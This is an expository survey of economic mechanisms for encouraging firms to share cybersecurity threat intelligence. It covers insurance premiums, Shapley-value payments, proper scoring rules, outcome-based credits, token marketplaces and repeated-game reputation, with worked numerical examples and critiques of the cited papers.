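Liu, Zafar and Au (2013), in *Rethinking FS-ISAC*, separate the two choices in a model of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's ISAC. They compare free membership, a fee proportional to a firm's assets, and a fee proportional to the information it requests. None of these fees depends on what the firm contributes. With free membership, at most one firm contributes, the one that gains most relative to its cost of sharing, and the others free ride. Under the third policy, no firm shares if the fee for full access rises in proportion to the information available, because the higher fee cancels out the benefit of extra reports.

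One proposal would replace the fee with an insurance premium. Each member pays the average expected loss of all members and receives full access to the shared information. The ISAC divides the premiums among the firms that suffer breaches, in proportion to their losses, so it never owes more than it has collected.

Liu and colleagues argue that members will share because better protection among members lowers everyone's premium, and conclude that the plan produces the socially best level of sharing. A simple example casts doubt on that conclusion. Suppose that in a group of ten identical firms, one firm's report would reduce each firm's expected loss by 1, for a total of 10. Without insurance, the firm saves 1 by reporting. With insurance, its premium falls by a tenth of the total reduction, so it again saves 1. If reporting costs 2, the firm withholds the report in both cases.

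The equations in *Rethinking FS-ISAC* lead to a different result because insured firms also cut their own security spending. A firm pays the full price of its own protection but receives only a tenth of the benefit, through a lower premium. It therefore stops spending while another dollar would still prevent ten dollars of losses. Shared intelligence is more valuable to firms this poorly protected, but no authority would want them to be in that position.

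Equal premiums also favour large firms, which have more to lose. Suppose a large firm expects to lose 12 and a small one 4, and sharing halves both losses. Each pays a premium of 4, so the large firm saves 8 and the small firm saves nothing. Liu and colleagues add a transfer from large firms to small ones equal to half the difference between their original expected losses. Here the transfer is 4, so both firms save 4. The budget balances only if there are as many large firms as small ones. With one large firm and nine small ones, a single payment of 4 would have to fund nine transfers of 4.

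The simulation follows 100 firms for 120 months. Without insurance, each firm has a 10% chance of a breach each month and loses up to 10% of its assets in each breach. Losses fall over time with the insurance plan and show no trend without it, although insured firms can lose more in the first few months because premiums use up money they would have spent on security. But the simulation assumes that insured firms share information and uninsured firms do not, so it illustrates the value of sharing and provides no evidence that insurance would persuade firms to share.

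### Dividing the gains with the Shapley value

With one large firm and one small one, the transfer splits the gain from cooperating equally. The Shapley value extends this idea to any number of firms. Imagine that firms join a group one at a time and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to the group's total payoff. A firm's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders. For n firms,

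φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include firm i, s is the number of firms in S, and w(S) is the most that the group can earn on its own.

In a network of three firms, A is linked to both B and F. Each firm's intelligence is worth 2 to a neighbour, and sharing costs A 1.5, B 0.5 and F 2.5. A and B together earn 4 − 2 = 2. A and F together earn 4 − 4 = 0. B and F together earn nothing because they have no link. All three together earn 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. The table shows what each firm adds in every order in which the firms could join.

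| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | F adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, F | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| A, F, B | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| B, A, F | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B, F, A | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| F, A, B | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| F, B, A | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **0.5** |

Without payments, full sharing gives A 2.5, B 1.5 and F −0.5. To reach the Shapley values, A pays a fee of 1, F receives a reward of 1, and B neither pays nor receives. F's minimum payment is 0.5, so this rule also gives F part of the gain that F makes possible. *Fair and private rewarding in a coalitional game of cybersecurity information sharing* uses the Shapley value to set firms' rewards and fees in this way.

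The budget always balances, because the values add up to what the whole group earns. In the reciprocal model, a new firm adds at least as much to a group as to any smaller group within it. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1971 that in games with this property, no subgroup can earn more by breaking away.

The calculation requires an estimate of what every possible group of firms would earn. The number of orders to consider also grows from six for three firms to more than 3.6 million for ten. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan designed the agreeable allocation, a restricted version of the Shapley value, partly to make the computation easier.

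### Firms that leave and still benefit

Shapley's result assumes that firms that break away lose the benefit of what the remaining firms do. In security, a firm that leaves often still benefits, because it is safer when its partners are well protected, whether or not it helped pay for their protection. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) shows that this continuing benefit can make a self-funding scheme impossible.

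In their model, each firm chooses how much to invest in security. The cost of investment is continuous, increasing and convex, so each extra unit of security costs at least as much as the one before. A firm's expected loss is continuous and strictly convex in all firms' investments, and never rises when any firm invests more. Every firm knows the others' costs and losses. The scheme assigns each firm a tax, which may be negative, and each firm minimises the sum of its expected loss, investment cost and tax.

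A firm deciding whether to leave compares staying with an "exit equilibrium". In this equilibrium, the remaining firms choose the investments that minimise their combined costs, the leaver chooses what is best for itself, and each side responds optimally to the other. The theorem states that no tax scheme can guarantee all of the following in every game of this kind:

- The firms' investments minimise their total costs.
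- Every firm does at least as well by staying as it would in the exit equilibrium.
- The taxes add up to zero or more.

Examples in which the three conditions conflict are enough for the proof. In one, a central firm's investment protects itself and nine others, while each of those nine protects only itself and the central firm. If a firm protected by z units of investment expects to lose 100e^(−z), and each unit costs 10, total costs are lowest when the central firm does all the investing and buys about 4.6 units.

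| | Cost inside the scheme, before taxes | Cost if it alone leaves | Most it would pay to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central firm | 47 | 33 | −14 |
| Each of the other nine | 1 | 1.11 | 0.11 |

The central firm must receive about 14 to stay, because on its own it would buy only half as much security. The other nine firms will pay only about 1 in total, which leaves a deficit of 13. If one of those nine leaves, it loses very little, because the central firm reduces its investment only slightly, to suit nine firms instead of ten.

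Yet without the scheme, each of the nine would expect to lose 10 instead of 1, so together they would pay up to 81 to keep it from collapsing. Each refuses because it expects the scheme to continue anyway.

Naghizadeh and Liu's other example approximates an attacker who breaks in through the least protected firm. A deficit is unavoidable there too once the group is large enough.

They also examine two well-known tax schemes. The Pivotal mechanism taxes or rewards each firm according to how its participation changes the others' costs. It always keeps firms in but may run a deficit. The Externality mechanism taxes each firm according to how much it benefits from other firms' investments. Its budget always balances, but some firms may leave. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) had found that its own scheme could also lose firms, and left open whether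 another scheme could avoid this.

Both mechanisms can satisfy all three conditions on networks where firms depend more on one another's investments than on their own and a firm that left would have to invest for itself. Each member then invests more because the others do. The theorem also covers only a single round of decisions. *A Dynamic Incentive Mechanism for Security in Networks of Interdependent Agents*, by Farhadi, Tavafoghi and colleagues, presents a scheme for repeated decisions that is efficient, balances its budget and leaves firms willing to take part. The scheme uses the correlation over time in firms' security conditions.

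The same difficulty arises in the six-firm network without reciprocity, where the best outcome is for A to E to share and F to withhold. Each of the five gets 2.5 in the scheme but would get 4 from the others and pay nothing if it left, so it needs a payment of 1.5 to stay. F would contribute nothing because it receives A's intelligence whether or not it contributes. The scheme therefore needs 7.5 from outside, even though sharing raises the firms' total payoff by 13.5.

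### Shutting non-members out

Threat intelligence differs from security because its owner can refuse to share it. Naghizadeh and Liu explain that their result depends on the benefit reaching outsiders. If a scheme can exclude non-members, a firm that leaves loses the whole benefit, so the scheme can collect much more from its members. Under reciprocity, any of the six firms that leaves gets 0, so A to E together gain 13.5 when everyone shares, far more than the 0.5 that F needs.

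Firms may stay in the scheme even if outsiders still receive some of its intelligence. Suppose a firm outside the scheme receives a fraction of its neighbours' intelligence because someone forwards it. In the group of A to E alone, each member gets 2.5 by staying and 4 times that fraction by leaving, so all five stay as long as at most 62.5% leaks. Keeping F is harder, because F now needs 0.5 plus whatever it would receive from leaks, and A will pay at most 1. A can therefore fund F only if at most half leaks.

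The scheme must also be able to exclude members that pay but don't share. Otherwise, a firm can pay the fee to keep its access and avoid the burden of reporting, as in the fee policies that Liu and colleagues criticise. Measuring contributions is difficult, and a simple count of reports would reward firms for sending useless ones.

Uncertainty about others' security can also discourage firms from leaving. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan find that firms have a clear reason to cooperate across the whole network when each knows only its own costs and actions. An outsider can't tell whether its partners have removed their risks, so it can't safely stop guarding its links. If that information is public, a firm can stay out, see which partners are secure and save money at their expense. A scheme that publishes its members' security ratings could therefore make leaving more attractive.

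No scheme can exclude outsiders from every benefit of sharing. If members use shared reports to get an attacker's server shut down, every firm the attacker was targeting benefits. Members also may not want to exclude some outsiders, such as a supplier they depend on. If F supplied software to the other five, it could leave and still receive the most important warnings. Members might do better to pay for F's security directly. *Resource Pooling for Shared Fate* (Khalili, Zhang and Liu, 2020) studies a related approach, in which firms invest in one another's protection.

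## Paying for accurate intelligence rather than volume

The payments so far go to any firm that shares, as if sharing were a yes-or-no choice. An authority can easily see that a report has arrived, but often can't tell whether it is any good.

In the six-firm network, F needs a payment of 0.5 to break even, because a genuine report costs it 1.5 and A's intelligence is worth only 1. Suppose F could instead copy an old list of addresses from a public website for 0.1, and nobody could tell the difference. A genuine report would leave F with 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 0, while the copied list would leave it with 0.5 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.4. A larger payment wouldn't help, because it would add the same amount to both.

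Reciprocity also fails, because firms A to E would each save 1.4 by sending worthless lists while still receiving their neighbours' intelligence. The coordination problem therefore becomes a free-riding problem again.

A flat payment also attracts the wrong reports. Suppose sharing costs a firm 0.2 for a routine indicator and 2 for details of a previously unknown flaw, because those details reveal more about its defences. A payment of 1 per report would persuade the firm to share the indicator but not the details, even if the details are worth 50 times as much to other firms.

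Recipients can't easily solve the problem by inspecting reports before paying. As *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) points out, a recipient that already knew the information would not need anyone to share it. Reports also lose value quickly. A timely address can stop an attack, but a stale one is of little use even for investigating the attack afterwards.

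Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Free Riding*, argue that measuring contributions by the number of reports encourages firms to submit raw alerts from their security software rather than do the work of filtering and explaining them. They compared volume with quality for antivirus vendors that had labelled about 12,000 malware samples from 11 families. They scored quality by whether a label was correct, how specific it was, and how much the malware family mattered to recipients. Malware aimed at particular organisations counted five times as much as common software for flooding websites with traffic. Some vendors with very high volume scored close to zero on quality, while others with much lower volume scored well.

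These vendors were not responding to payments, so the comparison shows only that volume is a poor measure of quality. Some low scores may also be due to naming, because a vendor lost marks if it detected a sample but gave it a generic label. The method needs an assessor with a trusted set of similar samples, so it works worst for new threats, where good reports are most valuable.

### When to pay

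An authority can pay when a report arrives, after recipients have rated it, or after someone has confirmed whether it was right.

| Payment depends on | What the authority needs | How a firm can earn money without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A record that the report arrived | Send stale, duplicate or vague reports |
| Recipients' ratings | Honest ratings from firms that can judge the report | Exchange high ratings with friendly firms |
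| Later confirmation | An independent finding on whether the report was right | Report what everyone already knows |

Recipients know whether a report was clear and relevant to their systems, and an outside authority may not. But a firm that blocks an address often never learns whether an attack would have come from it, and a competitor may give a useful report a low rating. Waiting for confirmation that a report was accurate avoids these problems, but it may take months, and many addresses are never confirmed.

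Paying for confirmed reports can still go wrong if the payment is too simple. If the authority pays 1 for each address that proves malicious and nothing for the rest, a firm gains by submitting any address with even a small chance of being malicious. If the authority also charges 1 for each harmless address, the firm submits only those it thinks are more likely malicious than not. But recipients still can't tell an address the firm considers 51% likely to be malicious from one it considers 99% likely. They might want to watch the first and block the second, so the authority should ask firms to report the probability.

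### Scoring rules

A scoring rule sets a payment based on the probability a forecaster reported and what then happened. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a rule as proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one.

The quadratic or Brier score is strictly proper. In one common form, it pays

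S = 1 − (r − y)²

where r is the reported probability that an address is malicious, and y is 1 if it proves malicious and 0 if it proves harmless. The table shows the payments to a firm that believes the probability is 0.7.

| Report | Payment if malicious | Payment if harmless | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
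| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

The firm's expected payment is highest when it reports 0.7. In general, a firm with belief q expects a payment of 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)². Only the last term depends on the report, so the expected payment is highest when r = q. The error must be squared because if the rule paid 1 minus the plain distance between r and y, the same firm would expect 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from reporting 1, so it would exaggerate. Forecasting websites already use strictly proper rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

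Truthfulness alone doesn't stop firms from sending useless reports. Suppose 1 in 100 addresses is malicious. A firm that knows nothing else about an address can report 0.01 and expect a payment of about 0.99, which is more than the 0.79 it would expect from a real lead. It could therefore earn a lot by submitting forecasts about ordinary addresses.

The authority can prevent this by subtracting the score that a report of 0.01 would have earned. Gneiting and Raftery's results imply that the rule stays proper, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on what the firm reports. The uninformed firm now gets 0, and the firm with the lead expects (0.7 − 0.01)², or about 0.48. To deal with duplicates, the authority could instead subtract the score of the latest forecast made by another firm. A firm that repeated a neighbour's 0.7 would then earn nothing, while one with evidence that raised the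 probability to 0.9 would expect 0.04. However, firms would sometimes owe money. The firm with the lead loses about 0.49 if the address turns out to be harmless, so the authority would need to hold a deposit.

Payments that depend on chance also deter cautious firms. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Under a quadratic rule scaled to 100, a truthful report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, while reporting 50% pays 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst will report 50%. If the authority knows how risk-averse a firm is, it can adjust the payments to restore truthfulness. Rules that work for every degree of risk aversion in their model can reveal little more than which outcome the firm thinks is more likely. The problem matters more for small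 firms, because a large company that makes many forecasts has little reason to worry about the risk in any one of them.

A proper rule may also pay too little to make an investigation worthwhile. Suppose a firm's belief about an address is 0.5, and investigating would move it to either 0.9 or 0.1. Under the quadratic rule, investigating raises the firm's expected payment from 0.75 to 0.91, a gain of 0.16. If the authority instead pays 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the gain is 0.4. A firm whose investigation costs 0.3 would investigate only under the second rule, but recipients would no longer learn how confident the firm was.

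The best compromise depends on what the authority knows about the evidence firms can collect. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic and logarithmic rules each give the strongest incentive to investigate in some circumstances.

### Credit for verified outcomes

Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, build a scheme for competing firms around a strictly proper rule. Their main example is money laundering. Criminals move money through several banks, so each bank sees only part of the trail. Each bank trains a detection model on its own transactions and sends only the model's parameters to a coordinator, which averages the models and returns the result to every bank. A regulator then uses the combined risk scores to decide which accounts to freeze, and investigators establish the truth later, typically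 after weeks or months.

A bank has two reasons to understate the risks it sees. High scores lead to investigations that it must help pay for, and an informative model may reveal something about its customers to competitors. Most of the benefit of better detection goes to other banks.

The scheme, which Ni and colleagues call Temporal Value Assignment, gives each bank a credit account. When investigators settle a case in period T, the bank's account grows by

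Σ γ^(T − t) × C × S(rₜ, y)

where the sum runs over the periods before T, rₜ is the probability that the bank's model gave in period t, and C is the value at stake. S is a strictly proper score, such as the quadratic one, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The credit is not cash. It reduces the bank's regulatory penalties or gives it better access to the shared model.

In the scheme as described, banks earn credit when investigators confirm that a transfer was illicit. Taken literally, this rule would remove the incentive to report truthfully. A bank that believes a transfer has a 0.7 probability of being illicit would expect a score of 0.7 by reporting 1 but only 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.64 by reporting 0.7, because it would lose nothing on transfers that proved harmless. The proof relies on scoring harmless transfers as well as illicit ones, so a working scheme would have to score both.

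The formula also gives the earliest warnings the least weight. With γ at 0.87, the value Ni and colleagues estimate to be best, a forecast made one period before confirmation has a weight of 0.87, and one made ten periods before has a weight of 0.25. A bank that spots a case early still earns more in total, because it collects a high score for more periods. Measuring the delay from the date of the transfer instead would give the earliest forecasts the most weight.

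### The truthfulness theorem

The theorem states that truthful reporting is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, which means that each bank does best on average by reporting its true beliefs if the others do. It requires the credit to exceed the bank's compliance and leakage costs, and it relies on these assumptions:

- The chance that investigators settle a case does not depend on the bank's own report about it.
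- The value of catching an illicit transfer falls at a constant rate over time.
- Investigations, and therefore compliance costs, depend on all the banks' combined reports.
- A bank's loss from leaks rises with how much its report reveals.
- With m banks, no bank's share of the combined report is more than a fixed multiple of 1/m, and a small change in that report has only a small effect on the number of investigations.

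With a finite number of banks, the result is only approximate. Suppose a bank's report r raises the combined score by r/m, and its compliance cost is c times the combined score. Reporting r instead of its belief q costs it C(r − q)² in credit and adds cr/m to its compliance cost. The total is lowest at

r = q − c/(2Cm)

The bank therefore understates its belief by an amount of order 1/m. If c and C are both 1 and q is 0.7, it reports 0.65 in a group of 10 and 0.695 in a group of 100.

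In another example, a bank believes that three transfers are illicit with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Reporting these probabilities truthfully earns an expected credit of 2.39C. Reducing each reported probability by a fifth lowers the expected credit to 2.33C (the paper prints 2.357C), and in a large group the saving in compliance costs is too small to offset the loss.

The effect of group size depends on whose reports trigger the costs. If a bank's own report caused it to be investigated, c would not be divided by m, and the bank in the first example would report 0.2 however large the group was. Threat intelligence seems closer to this case, since the firm that writes a report does the work and bears the risk of a leak. A fixed cost of writing reports would not distort what a firm says, but it could stop the firm from reporting at all, so the authority would still have to cover it.

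The assumption about investigators is also doubtful for threat intelligence, where analysts mostly check flagged addresses. Suppose they check only reports of 0.5 or more. A firm with a belief of 0.3 gets nothing if it reports truthfully, because nobody checks the address. If it reports 0.5 instead, it is certain to get 0.75. The authority could remove this incentive by checking a random sample of addresses, regardless of what firms reported about them.

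The proof also has a gap. It compares a bank's leakage cost with the total credit from truthful reporting, but it should use only the extra credit that truthful reporting earns over a report that reveals nothing. Suppose a bank assigns a 0.7 probability of being illicit to 1 in 70 transfers and knows the rest are harmless, so 1% are illicit overall. Truthful reports earn an average score of 0.997, while reporting 0.01 for every transfer earns 0.9901. A leakage cost of 0.007 per transfer is enough to make the uninformative report the better choice.

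### Whether the scheme pays for itself

Ni and colleagues assert, without proof, that the scheme finances itself from the gains on confirmed illicit cases and needs no budget in advance. A regulator that reduces penalties gives up revenue, and the formula does not cap total credit at the value of the crimes it helps to stop.

With the quadratic score, credit could greatly exceed that value. Suppose investigators check 100 transfers worth 1 each, of which one is illicit. Catching it saves at most 1, but a bank can earn about 99 in credit for one period by reporting a 0.01 probability for every transfer. Subtracting the score of that uninformative forecast limits the bank's expected credit to 0.99. If several banks made forecasts in turn, the authority could score each against the one before. The intermediate scores would then cancel out, so the banks' total credit would stay within the same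 limit.

Even then, somebody must collect the gains. Authorities can sometimes seize laundered money, but when a warning stops a cyberattack, the gain is a loss that other firms avoided. An authority would have to charge those firms to collect any of it.

### Why a firm's share depends on its links

Ni and colleagues also measure each bank's contribution to the group by its Shapley value, the average of what the bank adds over all possible orders of joining. They assume the group's value is the sum of the values of the links between banks. For two linked banks, the chance of detecting an illicit transfer between them is p⁰ if neither takes part, pᴸ if one does and pᴴ if both do. The link's value is this chance multiplied by the volume of transfers and the cost of missing an illicit one.

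Because values add up, we can consider each link separately. In a random order, bank i joins before its neighbour half the time and raises the chance of detection by pᴸ − p⁰. The other half of the time it joins second and raises the chance by pᴴ − pᴸ. The average is

½(pᴸ − p⁰) + ½(pᴴ − pᴸ) = ½(pᴴ − p⁰)

The middle term cancels out, so each bank gets half of what the link gains when both take part. If a link is worth 1 when neither bank takes part, 3 when one does and 8 when both do, each bank's share is 3.5. A bank's Shapley value is the sum of its shares over all its links, which is its weighted degree, with each link weighted by its gain. Ni and colleagues conclude that a regulator should recruit the banks that do the most business with other banks, which may not be the largest banks.

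In the six-firm network, a link is worth 2 when both firms share and 0 otherwise. Each firm's share before costs is therefore 1 per neighbour, or 5 for A, 4 for each of B to E, and 1 for F. The firms already receive these amounts in intelligence, so the rule would not move any money, and F would still lose 0.5 by sharing. The earlier three-firm calculation gave F a reward because it included the costs of sharing.

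Ni and colleagues propose multiplying each bank's credit by the ratio of its Shapley value to the average. Among the six firms, A would earn credit at about 1.36 times the standard rate and F at about 0.27 times. Minimum payments have the opposite effect because they go to firms with few neighbours. An authority that wanted F to take part might therefore need to pay it a fixed sum as well as credit for accuracy.

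Adding up links also ignores overlap. If five firms report the same address, the fifth report adds nothing, but the formula still counts all of that firm's links. The formula also can't assign a member a negative contribution, yet in a simulation by Ni and colleagues, removing the United States, the largest of seven markets, slightly improved the group's detection, as did removing Spain. The result for the United States supports their view that size is a poor guide to contribution.

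### The welfare comparison

Ni and colleagues compare different arrangements in a simulation of money-laundering detection. The simulation uses artificial records of about 1.4 million transactions in seven markets, with each market representing one institution. They measure welfare as the value of detection minus the costs of compliance, leaks and lost business, and report it as a percentage of the best attainable.

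| Arrangement | Welfare | Illicit transfers missed | Markets taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 54% | 21.9% | None |
| Mandated sharing without incentives | 56% | 21.4% | Seven |
| Voluntary sharing without incentives | 62% | 20.7% | Five |
| Credit for verified outcomes | 87% | 10.4% | Seven |
| Best attainable | 100% | 6.8% | Seven |

The mandate achieves almost nothing because it requires firms to take part but gives them no reason to be accurate. Welfare also depends on who takes part, and falls to 74% when the credit scheme covers only the United States and China.

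None of these figures comes from threat intelligence. Ni and colleagues argue that their framework extends to it because security teams also hold fragments of information and have private reasons to withhold them. The 87% also depends on the theorem. Detection in that row is as accurate as in a separate run where the researchers set every bank to report truthfully, so the figure measures how valuable honest reports would be if the credits produced them.

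### When a mandate does harm

A mandate leaves firms worse off than no sharing if the reports they send are worth less than the cost of producing, handling and leaking them. Suppose a law requires each of the six firms to send a report to all its neighbours, and each sends a worthless list that costs 0.1 to prepare. If recipients spend 0.05 checking each list they receive, the firms lose 0.6 on preparing the lists and 1.1 on checking them, whereas they would lose nothing without the law.

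In Ni and colleagues' model, competition causes the harm. Customers dislike delays and frozen accounts, so a bank that looks for crime more carefully loses business to its rivals. When this pressure is strong enough, banks understate risk so much that the combined detection model becomes worse than the one each bank would have built alone, and they still bear the costs of taking part. Ni and colleagues assume that detection suffers in this way, but a bank that could keep using its own detection model would avoid that part of the loss.

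Ni and colleagues call this result the "backfiring mandate", but their formal statement concerns voluntary sharing without incentives. The argument fits compulsory sharing better, because a bank that lost by joining a voluntary scheme could stay out, as they themselves point out for the case without competitive pressure. They also show that even a mandate that produced fully honest reports would do worse than the credit scheme if the competitive costs were high enough. In the simulation, the mandate without incentives does slightly better than no sharing, so a mandate that does worse than no sharing remains a theoretical possibility.

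### Tokens and blockchains

Several projects reward reports with digital tokens recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Tariq, Qayyum and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain and Distributed Ledger Technologies for Cyberthreat Intelligence Sharing*, explain that nobody can tamper with data once it is on the ledger. This protects a report from later changes but doesn't make it accurate, so each scheme still needs someone to verify reports.

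*DEALER* (Menges, Putz and Pernul, 2020) proposes a marketplace in which registered specialists, such as threat intelligence vendors, verify reports. The system picks three verifiers at random for each report. They rate it from 1 to 5 for completeness, relevance and similar qualities, and give a low score to apparent duplicates. The seller pays them a fee of about 60% of the report's price. A firm that asks 10 tokens for a report therefore spends about 6 before it sells any copies, which discourages firms from submitting reports that nobody will buy.

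But the verifiers share the same fee whatever rating they give, so they have no financial reason to be careful. Other verifiers can vote to expel one who repeatedly submits careless ratings. Buyers also rate each report, but they do so when they confirm that they can open the file, which is usually too early to know whether the report was accurate. The seller gets paid even if the rating is poor.

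Menges and colleagues criticise two other designs on similar grounds. In TRIDEnT, the marketplace by Alexopoulos and colleagues, buyers check the alerts but can rate only a seller's whole stream, so a bad report can go unnoticed among good ones. The BLOCIS framework relies entirely on automated checks. *Blockchain-Based Model for Incentivized Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* combines user reviews with a formula that converts measures of quality into a reward of money and reputation.

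A token scheme could withhold part of the seller's payment until someone had confirmed the report. The ledger could release the money automatically, but a person or an organisation would still have to establish that the reported address was malicious.

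## Repeated dealings and ratings in place of money

Firms that expect to deal with one another for years have an incentive to share intelligence without being paid, because the others can stop sending intelligence to a firm if they find out it is withholding its own. Naghizadeh and Liu study when the prospect of being cut off is enough to sustain sharing.

### How patient firms must be

In the simplest game, each of N firms gains G from every other firm that shares and loses L if it shares itself. If the firms play only once, each does better by withholding, whatever the others do. Suppose instead that they play every month and don't know when the arrangement will end. (If they knew the last month, they would all withhold in it, then in the month before, and so on back to the start.) Each firm sees exactly who shared, and all follow the same rule of sharing until somebody withholds and then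 never sharing again.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on a payoff next month relative to the same payoff now. A firm has a low δ if it is short of cash or thinks the group may soon dissolve. A firm that always shares gets (N − 1)G − L every month, and the discounted total is that sum divided by 1 − δ. A firm that withholds gets (N − 1)G this month and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when

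((N − 1)G − L)/(1 − δ) ≥ (N − 1)G

which simplifies to

δ ≥ L/((N − 1)G)

For two firms with a gain of 5 and a loss of 2, δ must be at least 0.4. In a group of 21 with the same gain and loss, a δ of 0.02 is enough, because a firm that withholds loses the intelligence of 20 others. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms that pool market information. In that setting, voluntary sharing holds under a wider range of conditions as membership grows, because a firm that opts out loses access to a richer pool.

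Slow detection makes sharing much harder to sustain. If the others take k months to notice, δᵏ must be at least L/((N − 1)G). Two firms that need a monthly δ of 0.4 if they notice at once need about 0.93 if they take a year to notice.

On a network, a firm's degree (its number of neighbours) replaces N − 1 in the condition for sharing, so poorly connected firms need more patience. In the six-firm network, where intelligence is worth 1 and sharing costs 1.5, A needs a δ of at least 0.3, and B to E each need at least 0.375. F would need 1.5, which is impossible because δ cannot exceed 1. If F withholds, A has only four sharing neighbours and also needs at least 0.375.

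A firm needs at least L/(δG) neighbours that share. As δ approaches 1, this number approaches L/G, the cost divided by the value, which is the threshold in the reciprocal model. Repetition therefore turns a free-riding problem into a coordination problem, provided firms are patient and can see what others do.

The degree formula counts every neighbour equally, but in *Substitutability in Favor Exchange* (Çelebi, 2023), each additional relationship is worth less than the one before. If each of the ten firms in the earlier example, with a cost of 2, gains only the square root of the number of others sharing, nine partners supply a benefit of 3 instead of 9, and the required δ rises from 0.22 to 0.67.

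### Combining patience with payments

Now suppose an authority pays p each month to every firm that shares. The payment reduces the cost of sharing from L to L − p, so the condition becomes

δ ≥ (L − p)/((N − 1)G)

The more patient a firm is, the less it needs to be paid to share. For a given δ, the smallest sufficient payment is L − δ(N − 1)G, or zero if that is negative. The table applies this formula to the six firms, using each firm's degree in place of N − 1 and assuming that a firm shares when it breaks even.

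| δ | Payment to A | Payment to each of B to E | Payment to F | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.55 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When δ is 0, firms care only about the present, and the authority pays as much as in the one-shot game without reciprocity. When δ is 1, it pays as little as in the reciprocal model. When δ is 0.35, the prospect of losing future intelligence offsets 1.4 of the 1.5 that sharing costs each of firms B to E, so a payment of 0.1 to each is enough to get them to share.

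That payment has to continue for as long as the authority wants sharing. If it stopped, firms B to E would gain by withholding immediately. Announcing an end date would also weaken sharing before that date, because firms would expect sharing to collapse then.

Deposits work in a similar way. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) studies service providers that post collateral and forfeit it if they are caught cheating. To deter cheating in a single round, the forfeit must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the resulting increase in the chance of a penalty. If cheating saves a firm 1.5 and raises that chance by 10 percentage points, the firm must have at least 15 at risk. When the dealings continue, reputation can replace much or all of this collateral.

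### What a public rating adds

Firms can't tell exactly who has shared what they know. A member that reports nothing for a month may have had no attacks, or may have kept one quiet. The Cyber Threat Alliance requires members to supply a minimum amount of threat intelligence, according to the ISAO Standards Organization, but a firm can meet a minimum and still conceal its most valuable findings.

Naghizadeh and Liu therefore assume that observers judge a firm from outside, by looking for breaches or flaws it never reported. An observer wrongly suspects an honest firm, perhaps because the firm had not noticed the breach itself, with probability ε < 1/2, and detects a concealing firm with probability α > 1/2.

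In one version, a government body, research group or independent hacker publishes a verdict on every firm. The verdicts may be wrong, but all the firms see the same ones, so they agree on when a punishment starts and whom it applies to. Nobody mistakes a firm carrying out a punishment for one that is cheating.

Naghizadeh and Liu work through an example with two firms. If the rating clears one firm and flags the other, the cleared firm gets more from their future dealings and the flagged firm gets less. Without money, the flagged firm could, for example, keep sharing for a while as the other pauses. If the rating clears both or flags both, nothing changes in the simplest case. Their expression for the amount that must shift, as a discounted total, reduces to L/(α − ε), where α is the share of concealment that the rating flags and ε is the share of honest firms it wrongly flags. With L at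 2, the shift is 2.5 if α is 90% and ε is 10%, and 10 if they are 60% and 40%. When both firms are honest, each gains from wrong flags as often as it loses.

Naghizadeh and Liu use a 1994 result by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin to show that this works in general. The result is one of the "folk theorems", which show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. The theorem requires a public signal that helps to distinguish an honest firm from a concealing one, and to tell which of two firms concealed. Separate ratings meet both requirements as long as α and ε differ. Firms can therefore get nearly all the benefits of full sharing at some level of patience below 1.

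Naghizadeh and Liu leave open how that level depends on the rating's accuracy. A simple rule gives some idea. Suppose the group permanently expels any firm that receives a bad rating and admits a new one in its place. Let S be a member's monthly profit when everyone shares, (N − 1)G − L. An honest firm survives each month with probability 1 − ε, so membership is worth S/(1 − δ(1 − ε)). Concealing saves L but raises the chance of expulsion by α − ε. Sharing is worthwhile when

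δ ≥ L/((α − ε)S + (1 − ε)L)

The table applies this to the group of A to E, where S is 2.5 and L is 1.5.

| Concealing firms detected (α) | Honest firms wrongly suspected (ε) | Smallest sufficient δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.375 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.42 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.68 |
| 55% | 45% | None |

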